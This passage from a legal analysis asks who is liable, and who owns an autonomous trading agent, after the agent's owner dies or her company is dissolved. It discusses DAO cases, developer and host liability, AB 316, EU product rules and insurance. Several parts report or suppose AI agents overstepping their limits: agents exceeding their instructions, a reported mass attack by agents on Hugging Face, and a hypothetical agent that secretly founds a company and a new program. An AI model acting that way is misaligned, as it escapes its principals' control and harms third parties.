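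Appointing a receiver may not help if the dissolved company has no assets. In a 2008 case involving a Dow Chemical subsidiary, the Delaware courts refused to let a claimant use a receiver to get around the three-year limit when the company had none. Under *Krafft Murphy*, unused insurance can count as an asset. A cryptocurrency wallet presumably can too, so a receiver could collect the money an agent has available to spend. If the wallet is empty and there is no insurance, the injured person may have nobody to sue except a director who was personally at fault.

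### Reinstatement

Now suppose the state dissolved the company on March 1 because the trader had missed an annual report. The Model Act requires the state to warn the company first and give it 60 days to fix the problem. If the trader misses the warning too, the company can usually apply for reinstatement within two years. Reinstatement takes effect from the date of dissolution, as if the dissolution had never happened, and the March 5 order becomes an ordinary company debt. Delaware reaches a similar result when a company revives a charter it lost over unpaid franchise taxes.

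American courts disagree about when officers are personally liable for debts they take on for a company after the state has dissolved it. Some hold the officers liable, while others consider whether the officer knew of the dissolution or whether the company was later reinstated. An officer who learns that the company was dissolved for failing to file a report would be wise to file it right away.

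### Orders from a company that no longer exists

If the registrar had struck off and dissolved a UK company on March 1, there would have been no company to place the March 5 order, and its wallet would already have passed to the Crown. In *Cotronic v. Dezonie* (1991), a builder had signed a contract in the name of a company without knowing it was no longer on the register. The Court of Appeal treated the contract as void but let the builder claim a reasonable sum for his work. By the same reasoning, the supplier could probably claim the value of the stock from whoever kept it.

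The supplier might also have a claim against the person who appeared to be acting for the company. In *Salton v. New Beeston Cycle Co.* (1900), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit for a cycle company after it had dissolved. The other side wanted the solicitors to pay its costs. The judge refused, following *Smout v. Ilbery*, because the solicitors had once had authority and did not know that it had ended.

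Ten years later, the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *Yonge v Toynbee*, so the solicitors in *Salton* would probably have to pay today. Litigation Letter's *Liability for incorrect name* describes a more recent claim against solicitors who acted in an arbitration that began about 13 months after their corporate client ceased to exist.

In *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, Higgins complains that attempts to reconcile *Yonge* with the earlier *Drew v. Nunn* only added to the confusion. In *Drew*, a husband had to pay for goods his wife ordered after he became insane, because he had earlier led the tradesman to believe she could buy for him. A supplier to a struck-off company can't use that argument unless someone restores the company, so the intermediary's liability matters more.

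Directors can be liable in the same way. In *Firbank's Executors v Humphryes* (1886), the directors of a railway company gave a contractor debenture stock that the company had no power to issue, and they had to compensate him themselves. The High Court of Australia (1941) allowed a similar claim over goods supplied to a company that had not yet met the legal requirements to start business.

Those directors had dealt with the other side themselves, whereas the trader did nothing on March 5. The supplier would have to argue that by leaving the account open in the company's name, she was still asserting that the company existed and that the agent could buy for it. The argument would be much stronger if she had confirmed the order by email or known that the company was off the register.

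Even if the supplier won, it might not recover much. Damages for this kind of claim put the supplier where it would have been if the authority had been real. If the company could have paid only 39 cents on the dollar, as in the earlier calculation, the trader might owe $4,706 rather than $12,000.

### Restoring a UK company

The supplier may do better by applying to the court under section 1029 of the *Companies Act 2006* to restore the company to the register. According to the Insolvency Service's *Restoration to the register, the legislation*, the people who can apply include former directors, anyone who would have had a contract with the company if it had not dissolved, and anyone with a potential claim against it. The supplier and the injured customer both qualify. They normally have six years from the dissolution to apply, but a person who wants to sue for personal injury can apply at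 any time.

Under Section 1032 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the company then legally counts as never having been dissolved. A former director or member can sometimes get the same result more cheaply by applying to the registrar.

Courts had already given an earlier version of this rule a wide effect. In *Tyman's Ltd v. Craven* (1952), a majority of the Court of Appeal held that a company's restoration to the register validated an application for a new tenancy that it had made to a court while off the register. In *Peaktone Ltd v Joddrell* (2012), the Court of Appeal unanimously held that restoration validated a lawsuit that a man had brought against a dissolved company, as Corporate Law and Governance's *restoration to the register and the effect of section 1032* (2012) reports.

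The same rule should apply to an order that an agent placed. If the supplier has the company restored in September, the company probably owes $12,000 for goods ordered on March 5, when it did not exist. The trader also has a reason to have it restored, because a valid company debt would remove the basis for a claim that she falsely asserted authority.

A claimant who sues a dissolved company without having it restored to the register may lose. In *Cowley v. LW Carlisle* (2020), a man sued a dissolved former employer over hearing loss. The company remained dissolved, so the claim was a nullity, as Weightmans' *Court of Appeal issues guidance on restoring a dissolved company* puts it. Keoghs' *Restoring the Future?* (2020) contrasts the case with *Peaktone*, where the company was back on the register by the time its lawyers asked the court to throw out the claim.

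Restoration also doesn't undo everything that other people did while the company was dissolved. BAE Systems had agreed to arrange the sale of two properties to a company set up to buy them. Its contract let it withdraw if the buyer was struck off or dissolved, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Bridgehouse (Bradford No.2) Ltd v BAE Systems Plc* (2020). BAE withdrew, the buyer later returned to the register, and the High Court held that the termination stood. Erskine Chambers' *High Court considers whether contractual termination survives restoration to the register* explains that restoration gives force to the company's own acts during dissolution but doesn't reverse everyone else's. A supplier with a similar clause could cancel the March order before shipping, and the cancellation could stand even if the company were restored.

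A claimant also cannot count on extra time to sue. The Court of Appeal held, in a case described in St John's Chambers' *Davy v Pickering*, that a court can disregard the period of dissolution when it calculates a deadline, but only if the dissolution caused the delay. A supplier that knew the company had been dissolved and still waited would probably get no extension.

The table assumes that the company is responsible for the faulty item if it exists, and that neither claim is out of time.

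| Company's position | March 5 order | April 10 injury |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved in the US and winding up | The company probably owes; shareholders may have to return what they received | The same, with a firmer claim because the sale was part of winding up |
| Dissolved by a US state, then reinstated | The company owes | The company owes |
| Struck off and dissolved in the UK, not restored | No company owes; perhaps the director, or whoever kept the goods | No company to sue; the director only if personally at fault |
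| Struck off and dissolved in the UK, then restored | The company owes | The company owes |

Restoring a company can also help someone find out what its agent did. In *Re Client Connection Ltd*, as reported by XXIV Old Buildings, a bank asked the court to restore a dissolved company and wind it up to allow an investigation of certain transactions. A creditor of a company with an unexplained wallet could try the same.

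### Ooki DAO

A court has to decide whether an unregistered DAO is an organization that can be sued before deciding who is liable for its agent. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* was the first major US test of whether such a DAO can be sued.

The company bZeroX ran trading software until August 2021. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, then gave control to a DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the software, suspend trading and spend the treasury. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the founders transferred control to avoid regulation. It sued the DAO itself in September 2022.

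The DAO had no address, so the CFTC delivered its papers through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. A post about the lawsuit soon appeared in the forum. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Judge William Orrick held that the DAO could be sued. He reasoned that the people who controlled the software through their tokens together formed an unincorporated association. He rejected the argument of four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, that the DAO was a technology that nobody could sue. He also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens, before accepting that the DAO had been notified.

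Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests this was because anyone who did might have identified themselves as a member who could be liable. In June 2023, the same court's default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also banned further violations and ordered the website taken down. That order extends to hosting and domain-name providers, according to the CFTC (2023).

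The judgment shows that a claimant can win against a DAO that doesn't respond, and an abandoned DAO probably wouldn't respond. But Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's allegations were true, and he did not order any individual token holder to pay.

### Lido DAO

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido DAO tokens in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns fees by using it to help run the Ethereum blockchain. Samuels claimed the tokens were unregistered securities and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held its tokens.

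In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Vince Chhabria rejected an argument by a company called Dolphin that Lido was only autonomous software. He did so because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to. Each general partner is liable for all the partnership's obligations, unless the partners have validly arranged otherwise.

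Samuels argued that the partners were those able to "meaningfully participate" in running Lido. Judge Chhabria let the case proceed against three of the firms. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens and helped guide Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly had bought $25 million of tokens and used its votes to approve a further sale to itself. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint did not show that the firm had done more than buy tokens.

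Critics thought the ruling went too far. DL News quotes one who warned that even posting in a forum could make a member liable. That warning looks exaggerated, because the court dismissed Robot Ventures from the case. But the court did count an opinion Andreessen Horowitz had expressed about Lido's direction against the firm, along with its $70 million investment.

Chhabria was deciding only whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue, and he expected the evidence to show whether the partnership was narrower or broader. Another federal court had gone further in 2023 in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a negligence case over the same trading software as *Ooki*. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that the court accepted that holders of governance tokens could be general partners. *Sarcuni* would be more useful to an injured customer than a securities case.

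In January 2026, a California appeals court upheld the Dfinity Foundation's win in another lawsuit over governance tokens, according to Cravath's *Dfinity's Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026). The case concerned securities law, so it doesn't settle who a DAO's partners are.

### Members who stop voting

Token holders who never vote are probably still members of the DAO. Orrick wrote that they seem to belong because the purpose of a token is to be able to vote, and anyone who did not want that power could sell the tokens or give them away. His view was broader than the CFTC's theory, which counted only holders who had voted. But he was deciding whether the group could be sued, not whether a silent member must pay its debts. California law, for example, does not hold members of a nonprofit association liable merely because they are members.

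If a DAO is a partnership, whether an inactive token holder is a partner probably depends on the size of the holding. A large holder that stops voting could still take part in running the DAO, so it would remain a partner under Samuels's theory. Someone who held a few dollars' worth of tokens and never voted probably never became a partner.

Dolphin's argument would be stronger for an abandoned DAO. If nobody has voted for a year and it has no employees, its agent does look like software running by itself. But under partnership law, inactivity does not end a partnership, and even one that has formally dissolved continues until someone finishes winding it up.

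Suppose a DAO owns the reselling business, its treasury holds the $40,000, and nobody has voted since December. The agent places the same order in March and sells the same faulty item in April. If a California court treats the DAO as a partnership and allows both claims, creditors would normally have to use up the treasury first, leaving $62,000 unpaid. An investment fund with 30% of the tokens could be liable for all of that, even though it played no part in either transaction. The fund could ask the other partners to contribute if it could identify them.

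A large holder who sold her tokens on March 20 could still be liable for the March 5 order, because she was a partner when the agent placed it. She would probably owe nothing for the April sale. For up to two years after a partner leaves, California can hold her liable to an outsider who reasonably believed she was still a partner, but the customer probably did not know who she was. A holder who cannot find a buyer because the DAO is dead and its tokens are worthless could instead send them to an address that nobody controls and keep a record of the date.

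A person who buys tokens after the injury may be in a better position, because Chhabria noted that a partner may not be liable for what the partnership did before he joined. If that is right, someone who bought on May 1 could lose what he paid for his tokens but would not owe the customer anything himself. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that a buyer who becomes a partner might instead take on old liabilities without limit.

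The fund with 30% of the tokens could also propose taking away the agent's access to the treasury. If nobody else voted, the proposal would pass unless the DAO's rules required a higher turnout.

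## When the principal cannot pay: developers, hosts, payment firms and insurers

If the estate is the only source of money, the customer injured by the agent's April 10 sale recovers at most $45,000 of her $90,000 loss. She will look for somebody else who had a part in the sale and can still pay. The supplier has fewer options, because a business that has lost only money can rarely recover it under US negligence law.

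Her best defendant may have nothing to do with AI. The manufacturer of the faulty item is generally liable for its defects, and in some places the marketplace that listed it is too. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable (liable without fault) for a laptop battery that another business sold on its site.

The AI companies matter more if the manufacturer is bankrupt or impossible to find, or if the agent made the injury more likely. For example, suppose the manufacturer emailed the trader a recall notice on April 2. If the trader had been alive, he or she would probably have read it and taken the item off sale. The agent had no instructions about recalls and sold one of the recalled items eight days later.

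### The model developer

The customer could sue the model's developer for negligence. She would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby injured her. The developer would answer that it supplies the same model to thousands of businesses and had never heard of the trader or the recall. A product-liability claim for a defective design or a missing warning would also be difficult, because American courts don't usually hold the supplier of a sound component liable for a defect in the finished product unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product.

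The agent's unpredictability is a weaker excuse. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable. Their argument is about organizations that deploy agents, and it applies less well to a developer several steps removed from the sale.

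If the family tells the developer that the trader has died, the developer has a reason to close her account and can usually do so. No US court appears to have held that the developer must close it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may produce a ruling on what developers owe the public. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

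The case probably won't help the trader's customer. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so it was their principal as well as their developer. California also sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than for negligence. It seeks court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and OpenAI's profits, none of which would compensate someone hurt by a faulty product. Florida's June suit against OpenAI includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so it is more likely to test the duties that matter here.

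### The company that built the agent

The builder turned the model into a reselling agent and sold it to the trader. It chose what the agent checks before a sale, so it is much closer to the injury. (If the trader put the agent together herself, there is no separate builder to sue.)

The customer could argue that the design was defective because the agent could trade indefinitely without anyone confirming that its owner was still there. In many US states, the customer would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. One candidate is a prompt every 30 days, with the agent pausing if the owner doesn't answer. Even if the trader had answered a prompt on the day she died, the agent would have stopped by March 31, ten days before the sale. With a 45-day prompt, it might have run until April 15, after the sale. Either design would have stopped the March 5 order only if a prompt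 had fallen due in the first days of March.

The claimant would still have to show that the missing prompt led to her injury. If the trader would have sold the same item herself, the trader's absence made no difference. But a living owner would probably have acted on the recall notice, and that links the missing prompt to the injury.

US law is unsettled on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims over the design of a chatbot app go ahead, but that ruling came early in the case. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit left open whether an agent's provider can be liable in tort.

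The builder knows that some of its customers will die, so its duty to design the agent safely applies even if it never hears about this trader's death. Its position gets worse once the family tells it, because if it can then pause the agent and doesn't, it is knowingly helping a business trade with nobody in charge.

The estate may have a separate contract claim if the agent did not do what the builder promised. Any money from that claim goes to the estate's creditors in general. License terms often cap the claim at a year's fees, which would be $1,200 for an agent that costs $100 a month.

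### Hosts and payment firms after notice of a death

A hosting company's contract is with the trader and gives the injured customer no rights. Under negligence law, a business generally has no duty to protect strangers from what its customers do with an ordinary service. The injured customer would have to show that the host was itself careless or had a duty to step in.

The customer can best establish that the host owed her a duty by showing that it had notice of the owner's death. Under a rule called negligent entrustment, courts can hold someone liable for lending a car to a person he knows is unfit to drive. By analogy, a host that knows the owner is dead and the agent is still trading is supplying computing power to a business that nobody supervises. The analogy is imperfect, because a server isn't dangerous in itself and the host may not know what the agent sells. A message to the host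 that named the agent and the recalled item would give the customer a much stronger case than one that only reported the death.

Suppose the trader's sister writes to the host on March 3 to say that the trader has died. The host can't tell whether the message is genuine, and if the trader is alive, cutting off her service could breach their contract. A sensible host might email the trader and suspend the agent if two weeks passed without a credible reply. That would have stopped the agent on March 17, before the April sale, so a court could find that ignoring the message contributed to the injury. The host would not be to blame for the March 5 order, which came too soon after the notice. The same reasoning applies when a company dissolves, except that the host can check a public register instead of relying on a relative.

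A bank or card company also owes its duties mainly to its own customer. Someone who accuses a bank of assisting a wrong usually has to prove what the bank knew. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong. A bank may know that an account holder has died without knowing that her agent is selling recalled goods.

Notice matters more between the bank and the estate. If the bank lets the agent spend $5,000 on advertising three weeks after learning of the death, the personal representative can argue that the bank had no authority to pay and must put the money back. The injured customer benefits only indirectly, through the estate. If she and the supplier are its only creditors, she would receive about $4,400 of the $5,000.

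### People who knowingly profit

Knowledge of the death matters most for someone who uses that knowledge to make money. For example, a former assistant who still has the trader's password might hear in March that she has died, tell nobody and divert $3,000 of the agent's profits to himself. The personal representative can recover the money by proving that it belonged to the estate and that the assistant had no right to it.

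The customer wants much more than $3,000, so she needs to show that the assistant was running the agent. If he changed prices, ordered stock or kept the server paid, a court could treat him as the agent's new user, with his own duty to take care. He knew that nobody was reading the trader's email, which would make the missed recall look careless. A marketing firm that only kept collecting its usual fee would be much safer, even if it had heard of the death.

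### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the model developer, the agent's builder and probably the estate of a user who has died. A bank that only moved money probably did not develop, modify or use the AI, and it is debatable whether a host did.

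The customer still has to prove everything she had to prove before, so a host that owed her no duty wins even without the defense. The industry group TechNet had warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis for legislators, that the bill does not change the basis for liability. The committee also described the defense as theoretical and said nobody appeared to have used it in California.

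The statute also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Although a builder cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, it can still claim that nobody could have foreseen that a dead woman's agent would miss a recall.

The division of blame matters a great deal when one of the people at fault has died and left little money. Suppose a jury values the customer's medical bills and lost wages at $50,000 and her pain and suffering at $40,000, and puts 80% of the blame on the trader and 20% on the builder. In a California negligence case, she can collect all of the financial loss from either defendant, but only that defendant's share of the damages for pain and suffering. The builder owes $58,000, which is $50,000 plus 20% of $40,000. She has to seek the other $32,000 from the trader's estate.

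AB 316 doesn't identify which company to sue either. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a task that one company's agent hands to a second company's agent, which hands part of it to a third. Without a record of each handoff, the customer may be unable to show whose agent went wrong, so Srinivasan would require those records. One of her suggestions for dividing liability is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In the example, that would be the trader's builder.

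### The European Union's product rules

An injured customer in Europe may do better under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product-liability rules from 1985. As corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its builder gives it a different model.

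The directive counts software as a product and defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The model developer and the builder both fit that definition. A trader who built an agent for her own business might also fit, because the definition includes products developed for the manufacturer's own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

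The customer must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party. A European builder whose software was defective could therefore owe the whole $90,000, while the Californian builder owes $58,000.

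Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. The supplier's unpaid $12,000 invoice therefore doesn't qualify.

An owner's death can reduce the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer that controls an agent's updates is liable if the agent becomes unsafe for lack of one. The directive's preamble makes an exception if the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner didn't install it, and a dead owner can't install updates. A manufacturer therefore carries less risk if its agent needs the owner to approve updates than if the agent updates itself. This is a bad incentive because orphaned agents have no owner to approve them.

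The faulty item is a product too. If its manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can claim from the company that stored and shipped the item. If the agent itself imported the item in late March, a court might decide that a dead trader can't be an importer, and the warehouse company could then be liable for the injury.

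The directive also covers cases where the liable persons "are insolvent or have ceased to exist". Member states may then pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money, but they don't have to set one up.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A negligence claim against a host or a business that uses an agent therefore still depends on national law.

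### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI liability, but none appears to have become law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds on which people could sue a developer, including defective design and failure to warn. They would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

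*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The bill would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the current proposals, this one would probably help the trader's customer most.

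Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also have a bill on AI agents that hack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that they had introduced it, but *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) and *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it as planned. The bill wouldn't cover a faulty product. At the hearing described in the Roll Call and LaCasse articles, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, but only those tied to an AI-related cyber incident.

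### Paying for use that nobody can see

The main objection to making developers, hosts, payment firms and insurers pay is that they can't see how people use their products. A host may see only that a server is busy, and a developer may have sold a copy that runs on the customer's own laptop. If these companies were liable for every ownerless agent, they would charge their other customers more, or perhaps turn away older people because they are more likely to die.

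The usual answer to who should pay instead comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a lapsed account, that is often the host or the payment firm. Both already notice failed payments, and the host also knows when a customer stops answering its reminders. If following up on these signs cost a host 50 cents per account each year, it would pay for itself by preventing one $90,000 injury a year for every 180,000 accounts. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to tell whether it would.

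The reply is convincing only for accounts that lapse. The trader's agent has $40,000 in its wallet, and if it pays its host from that, the host will see a good customer, as the dead man in Valencia appeared to be for 15 years. It seems fair to hold a host or payment firm liable if it ignores a credible report of a death or a long-lapsed account, but much harder to justify holding it liable for a death it had no sign of.

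### Insurance, bonds and staked funds

A legislature could instead require money to be available before an agent starts trading. A liability policy pays only if the insured is legally responsible, so the customer would still have to prove her claim against the trader or the estate. But she wouldn't have to share the insurance money with the supplier. The Uniform Probate Code's deadline for claims against an estate doesn't prevent her from suing for up to the policy limit. In the UK, a 2010 statute lets her claim directly from the insurer if the insured died insolvent or was a company that has since dissolved.

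The policy has to be in force on April 10. An annual policy that the trader paid for in January would still be in force, but a monthly policy might have lapsed by then because the bank had blocked her card. The insurer's warnings might go to an inbox that only the agent reads. A law that required insurance could also require the insurer to tell the host when a policy lapses, and require the host to suspend the agent.

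A bond is a promise by a company called a surety to pay claims up to a fixed amount. The surety then seeks repayment from the estate. A stake is money locked in advance, often in a blockchain program, and released to claimants under set conditions. Xu also proposes holding each payment in escrow until the other side proves it has done its part. Escrow would have protected the supplier if the agent had locked up $12,000 before the goods shipped, but not a customer who was hurt weeks later. Xu would also let agents stake their reputations, but that would provide no money for an injured customer's hospital bill.

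The amounts below are illustrative. The smaller policy matches the $30,000 per person that California requires of drivers, and the bond matches the $25,000 the state requires of licensed building contractors. The table assumes that both claims succeed and the bond and the stake cover debts as well as injuries.

| Source of money | Pays toward the $90,000 injury | Leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy with a $100,000 limit | $90,000 | $0 |
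| Liability policy with a $30,000 limit | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $25,000 bond, shared with the supplier | $22,059 | $67,941 |
| $10,000 stake, shared with the supplier | $8,824 | $81,176 |

The stake is worth even less if it comes from the trader's own money, because that money would have gone to her creditors anyway. With no other debts or costs, the customer would receive $44,118 from the $50,000 estate. If $10,000 of the estate were staked for the customer alone, she would take that first and share the remaining $40,000 with the supplier for the rest of her claim, receiving $44,783 in total, a gain of $665. Minimum capital for an agent-run company has a similar weakness unless the company must keep the money in reserve.

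Insurance is the only one of these likely to cover a serious injury in full, and a policy that the builder buys for all its customers wouldn't lapse when one of them dies. Blycha and colleagues warn that if people had no practical way to insure against strict liability, it would discourage them from using agents at all. If a builder had 10,000 customers and their agents caused one $90,000 injury a year, the cover would cost $9 per customer a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. At ten injuries a year it would cost $90, and insurers have little claims history with which to estimate the injury rate.

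## Who owns an agent that nobody claims

Suppose the trader's family has never heard of her agent and nobody has asked a court to appoint a personal representative. Nearly every part of the agent still belongs to someone. Who owns those parts affects whether the $40,000 in the wallet can go toward the supplier's and customer's claims, and who has the right to switch the agent off.

### The parts of an agent

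The trader owned some parts of the agent, rented others and had a license to use the rest.

| Part | While she is alive | After her death |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the builder's software | Their makers own them and license them to her | The makers still own them; her license continues or ends according to its terms |
| Code, prompts and settings she wrote | She owns them, including any copyright | They pass to her heirs, subject to her creditors' rights |
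| Hosting and model accounts | She has a contract with each provider | The provider can often close the account or refuse to transfer it |
| Wallet keys | Anyone with a copy can use them | The same, whether or not that person is an heir |
| Money and stock | She owns them | They pass to her heirs, subject to her creditors' rights |

An heir may therefore own the $40,000 but lack the key needed to spend it, while a former assistant who has a copy of the key can spend money that belongs to the heir. The heir may also need a new software license to run the prompts she inherits, unless the software is open source and anyone can accept its terms.

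The agent's output is harder to classify. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. If the agent wrote its April product descriptions by itself, there is probably no copyright for the heirs to inherit. But the profits from its April sales belong to the estate if the estate owned the goods.

### Abandonment and finders' rights

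Property is abandoned when its owner deliberately gives it up. The trader didn't do that by dying, and her heirs can't give up something they don't know about. The Uniform Probate Code lets a personal representative abandon property that doesn't benefit the estate, but he should stop the agent first to avoid personal liability.

A finder's rights depend on how the owner lost the property. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant, where a $20 bill on the floor is lost and the customer who picks it up can usually keep it. A wallet is more likely to be mislaid, meaning its owner put it down and may come back for it, so the restaurant holds it for her. In *Benjamin v. Lindner Aviation* (1995), the Iowa Supreme Court treated money hidden in an airplane's wing as mislaid and refused to give it to the finder.

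Even a successful finder generally has to give the property back if the true owner turns up. If someone buys the trader's old laptop and finds the wallet key on it, he owns only the laptop, and the estate can still demand the $40,000.

### When the property passes to the state

If the trader dies in England with no will and no known relatives, her estate goes to the Crown as bona vacantia, or "vacant goods". The Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, collects it, as the UK government's page *Bona Vacantia* explains. US states also inherit when there are no heirs.

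Under section 1012 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the Crown also receives everything a UK company owned immediately before it dissolved, except what it held in trust for somebody else. A company still in liquidation keeps its property, according to the government manual *BVG1030*.

In the UK version of the example, the Crown therefore owns the wallet and the stock on the shelves from March 1. If the faulty item was already in stock then, the agent sold the Crown's property on April 10. Unless someone has the company restored to the register, the goods the agent ordered on March 5 probably still belong to the supplier, because the company no longer existed to buy them.

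The Crown gets the company's property without its debts. According to *Company and LLP strike-off, dissolution and restoration*, a Northern Ireland business guide, the Treasury Solicitor does not take the company's place and cannot pay its creditors, but can make discretionary payments to its former shareholders. The trader could therefore apply for some of the $40,000, while the supplier and the injured customer would first have to get the company restored.

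The Treasury Solicitor can also refuse the property on the Crown's behalf. Under section 1013, he can disclaim it within three years of learning that the Crown may own it. If someone with an interest in the property asks him to decide, the limit is normally shortened to 12 months. He gives up the right to disclaim if he takes possession of the property. Estates Gazette's *What is the effect on a freehold title that has been extinguished* describes the purpose of disclaimer as protecting the Crown from onerous liabilities.

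Whether the Crown would have to compensate the injured customer is less clear if it had done nothing with the agent. The act doesn't deal with software, but its rules on rentcharges, which are annual payments secured on land, offer a comparison. When such land passes to the Crown, the Crown is personally liable only for payments that fall due after it takes possession or control. By analogy, the Treasury Solicitor would probably owe nothing for a sale by an agent he had never heard of. If he logged in and kept the business running for its income, he would be in much the same position as any other operator.

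This gives the state a reason to take the wallet but disclaim the agent. A disclaimer wouldn't stop the agent either. It ends the company's rights and liabilities in the property, and a court can then transfer the property to someone who has an interest in it or is still liable for it. Until somebody applies for that transfer, a disclaimed agent on a prepaid server is about as close to ownerless as an ordinary agent can get.

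A buyer could instead ask to buy the agent's code from the Crown. The Crown sells a dissolved company's intellectual property at market value, and Taylor Wessing (2026) gives the minimum as £1,000 per right. The official guidance, *Buy intellectual property (BVC8)*, says the Crown doesn't guarantee that the company owned the rights being sold. Buying the copyright wouldn't give the buyer the company's hosting account or wallet key.

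US states have another way of collecting forgotten property. Banks and other firms must hand over accounts whose owners have been out of contact, usually for three to five years, and the state holds the money for the owner to claim. An orphaned agent could delay the handover, because an account that pays suppliers every week doesn't look forgotten. If the agent holds its own wallet key, there is no firm to hand anything over.

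### Fagan's orphan AI

Fagan writes mainly about agents that create other agents or lose any visible connection to an owner. In his central example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that could link two existing ones, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the agent finds several such inventions and creates another program and a company called Orphan, Inc. It then sells medical diagnostic software based on the inventions. Fagan has to assume a change in the law, because a corporation currently needs people behind it.

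He would give Orphan, Inc. and its profits to Parent under accession, the rule that the owner of one thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. He also rejects splitting the profits, because Parent would invest less in building useful agents if it lost what they produced. Under the same rule, the trader's estate would own any copies her agent made of itself and whatever those copies earned.

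If nobody can trace an agent to its maker, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it runs. An agent on a private server that only one firm uses should belong to that firm, and one in the cloud should belong to the first person to gain decrypted access. He would not give it to the cloud company, which has no more reason than anyone else to put the agent to good use.

| Rule | Who owns the agent | What it encourages | Its weakness |
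|---|---|---|---|
| Accession | Its maker, or the user of the private server | Investment in building agents | An owner can hide the connection to avoid taxes and liability |
| First possession | The first person to gain control | Quick capture | Several people may pay for the same race |
| Default state ownership | The government | Little, until the government gains control | Without rivals, officials have no reason to hurry |

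Fagan suggests that governments or charities offer a subsidy or bounty when capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth, including for taking control of agents that hack or defraud people. He argues against state ownership except where the government is the best user of the agent, as with an automated tax-filing service.

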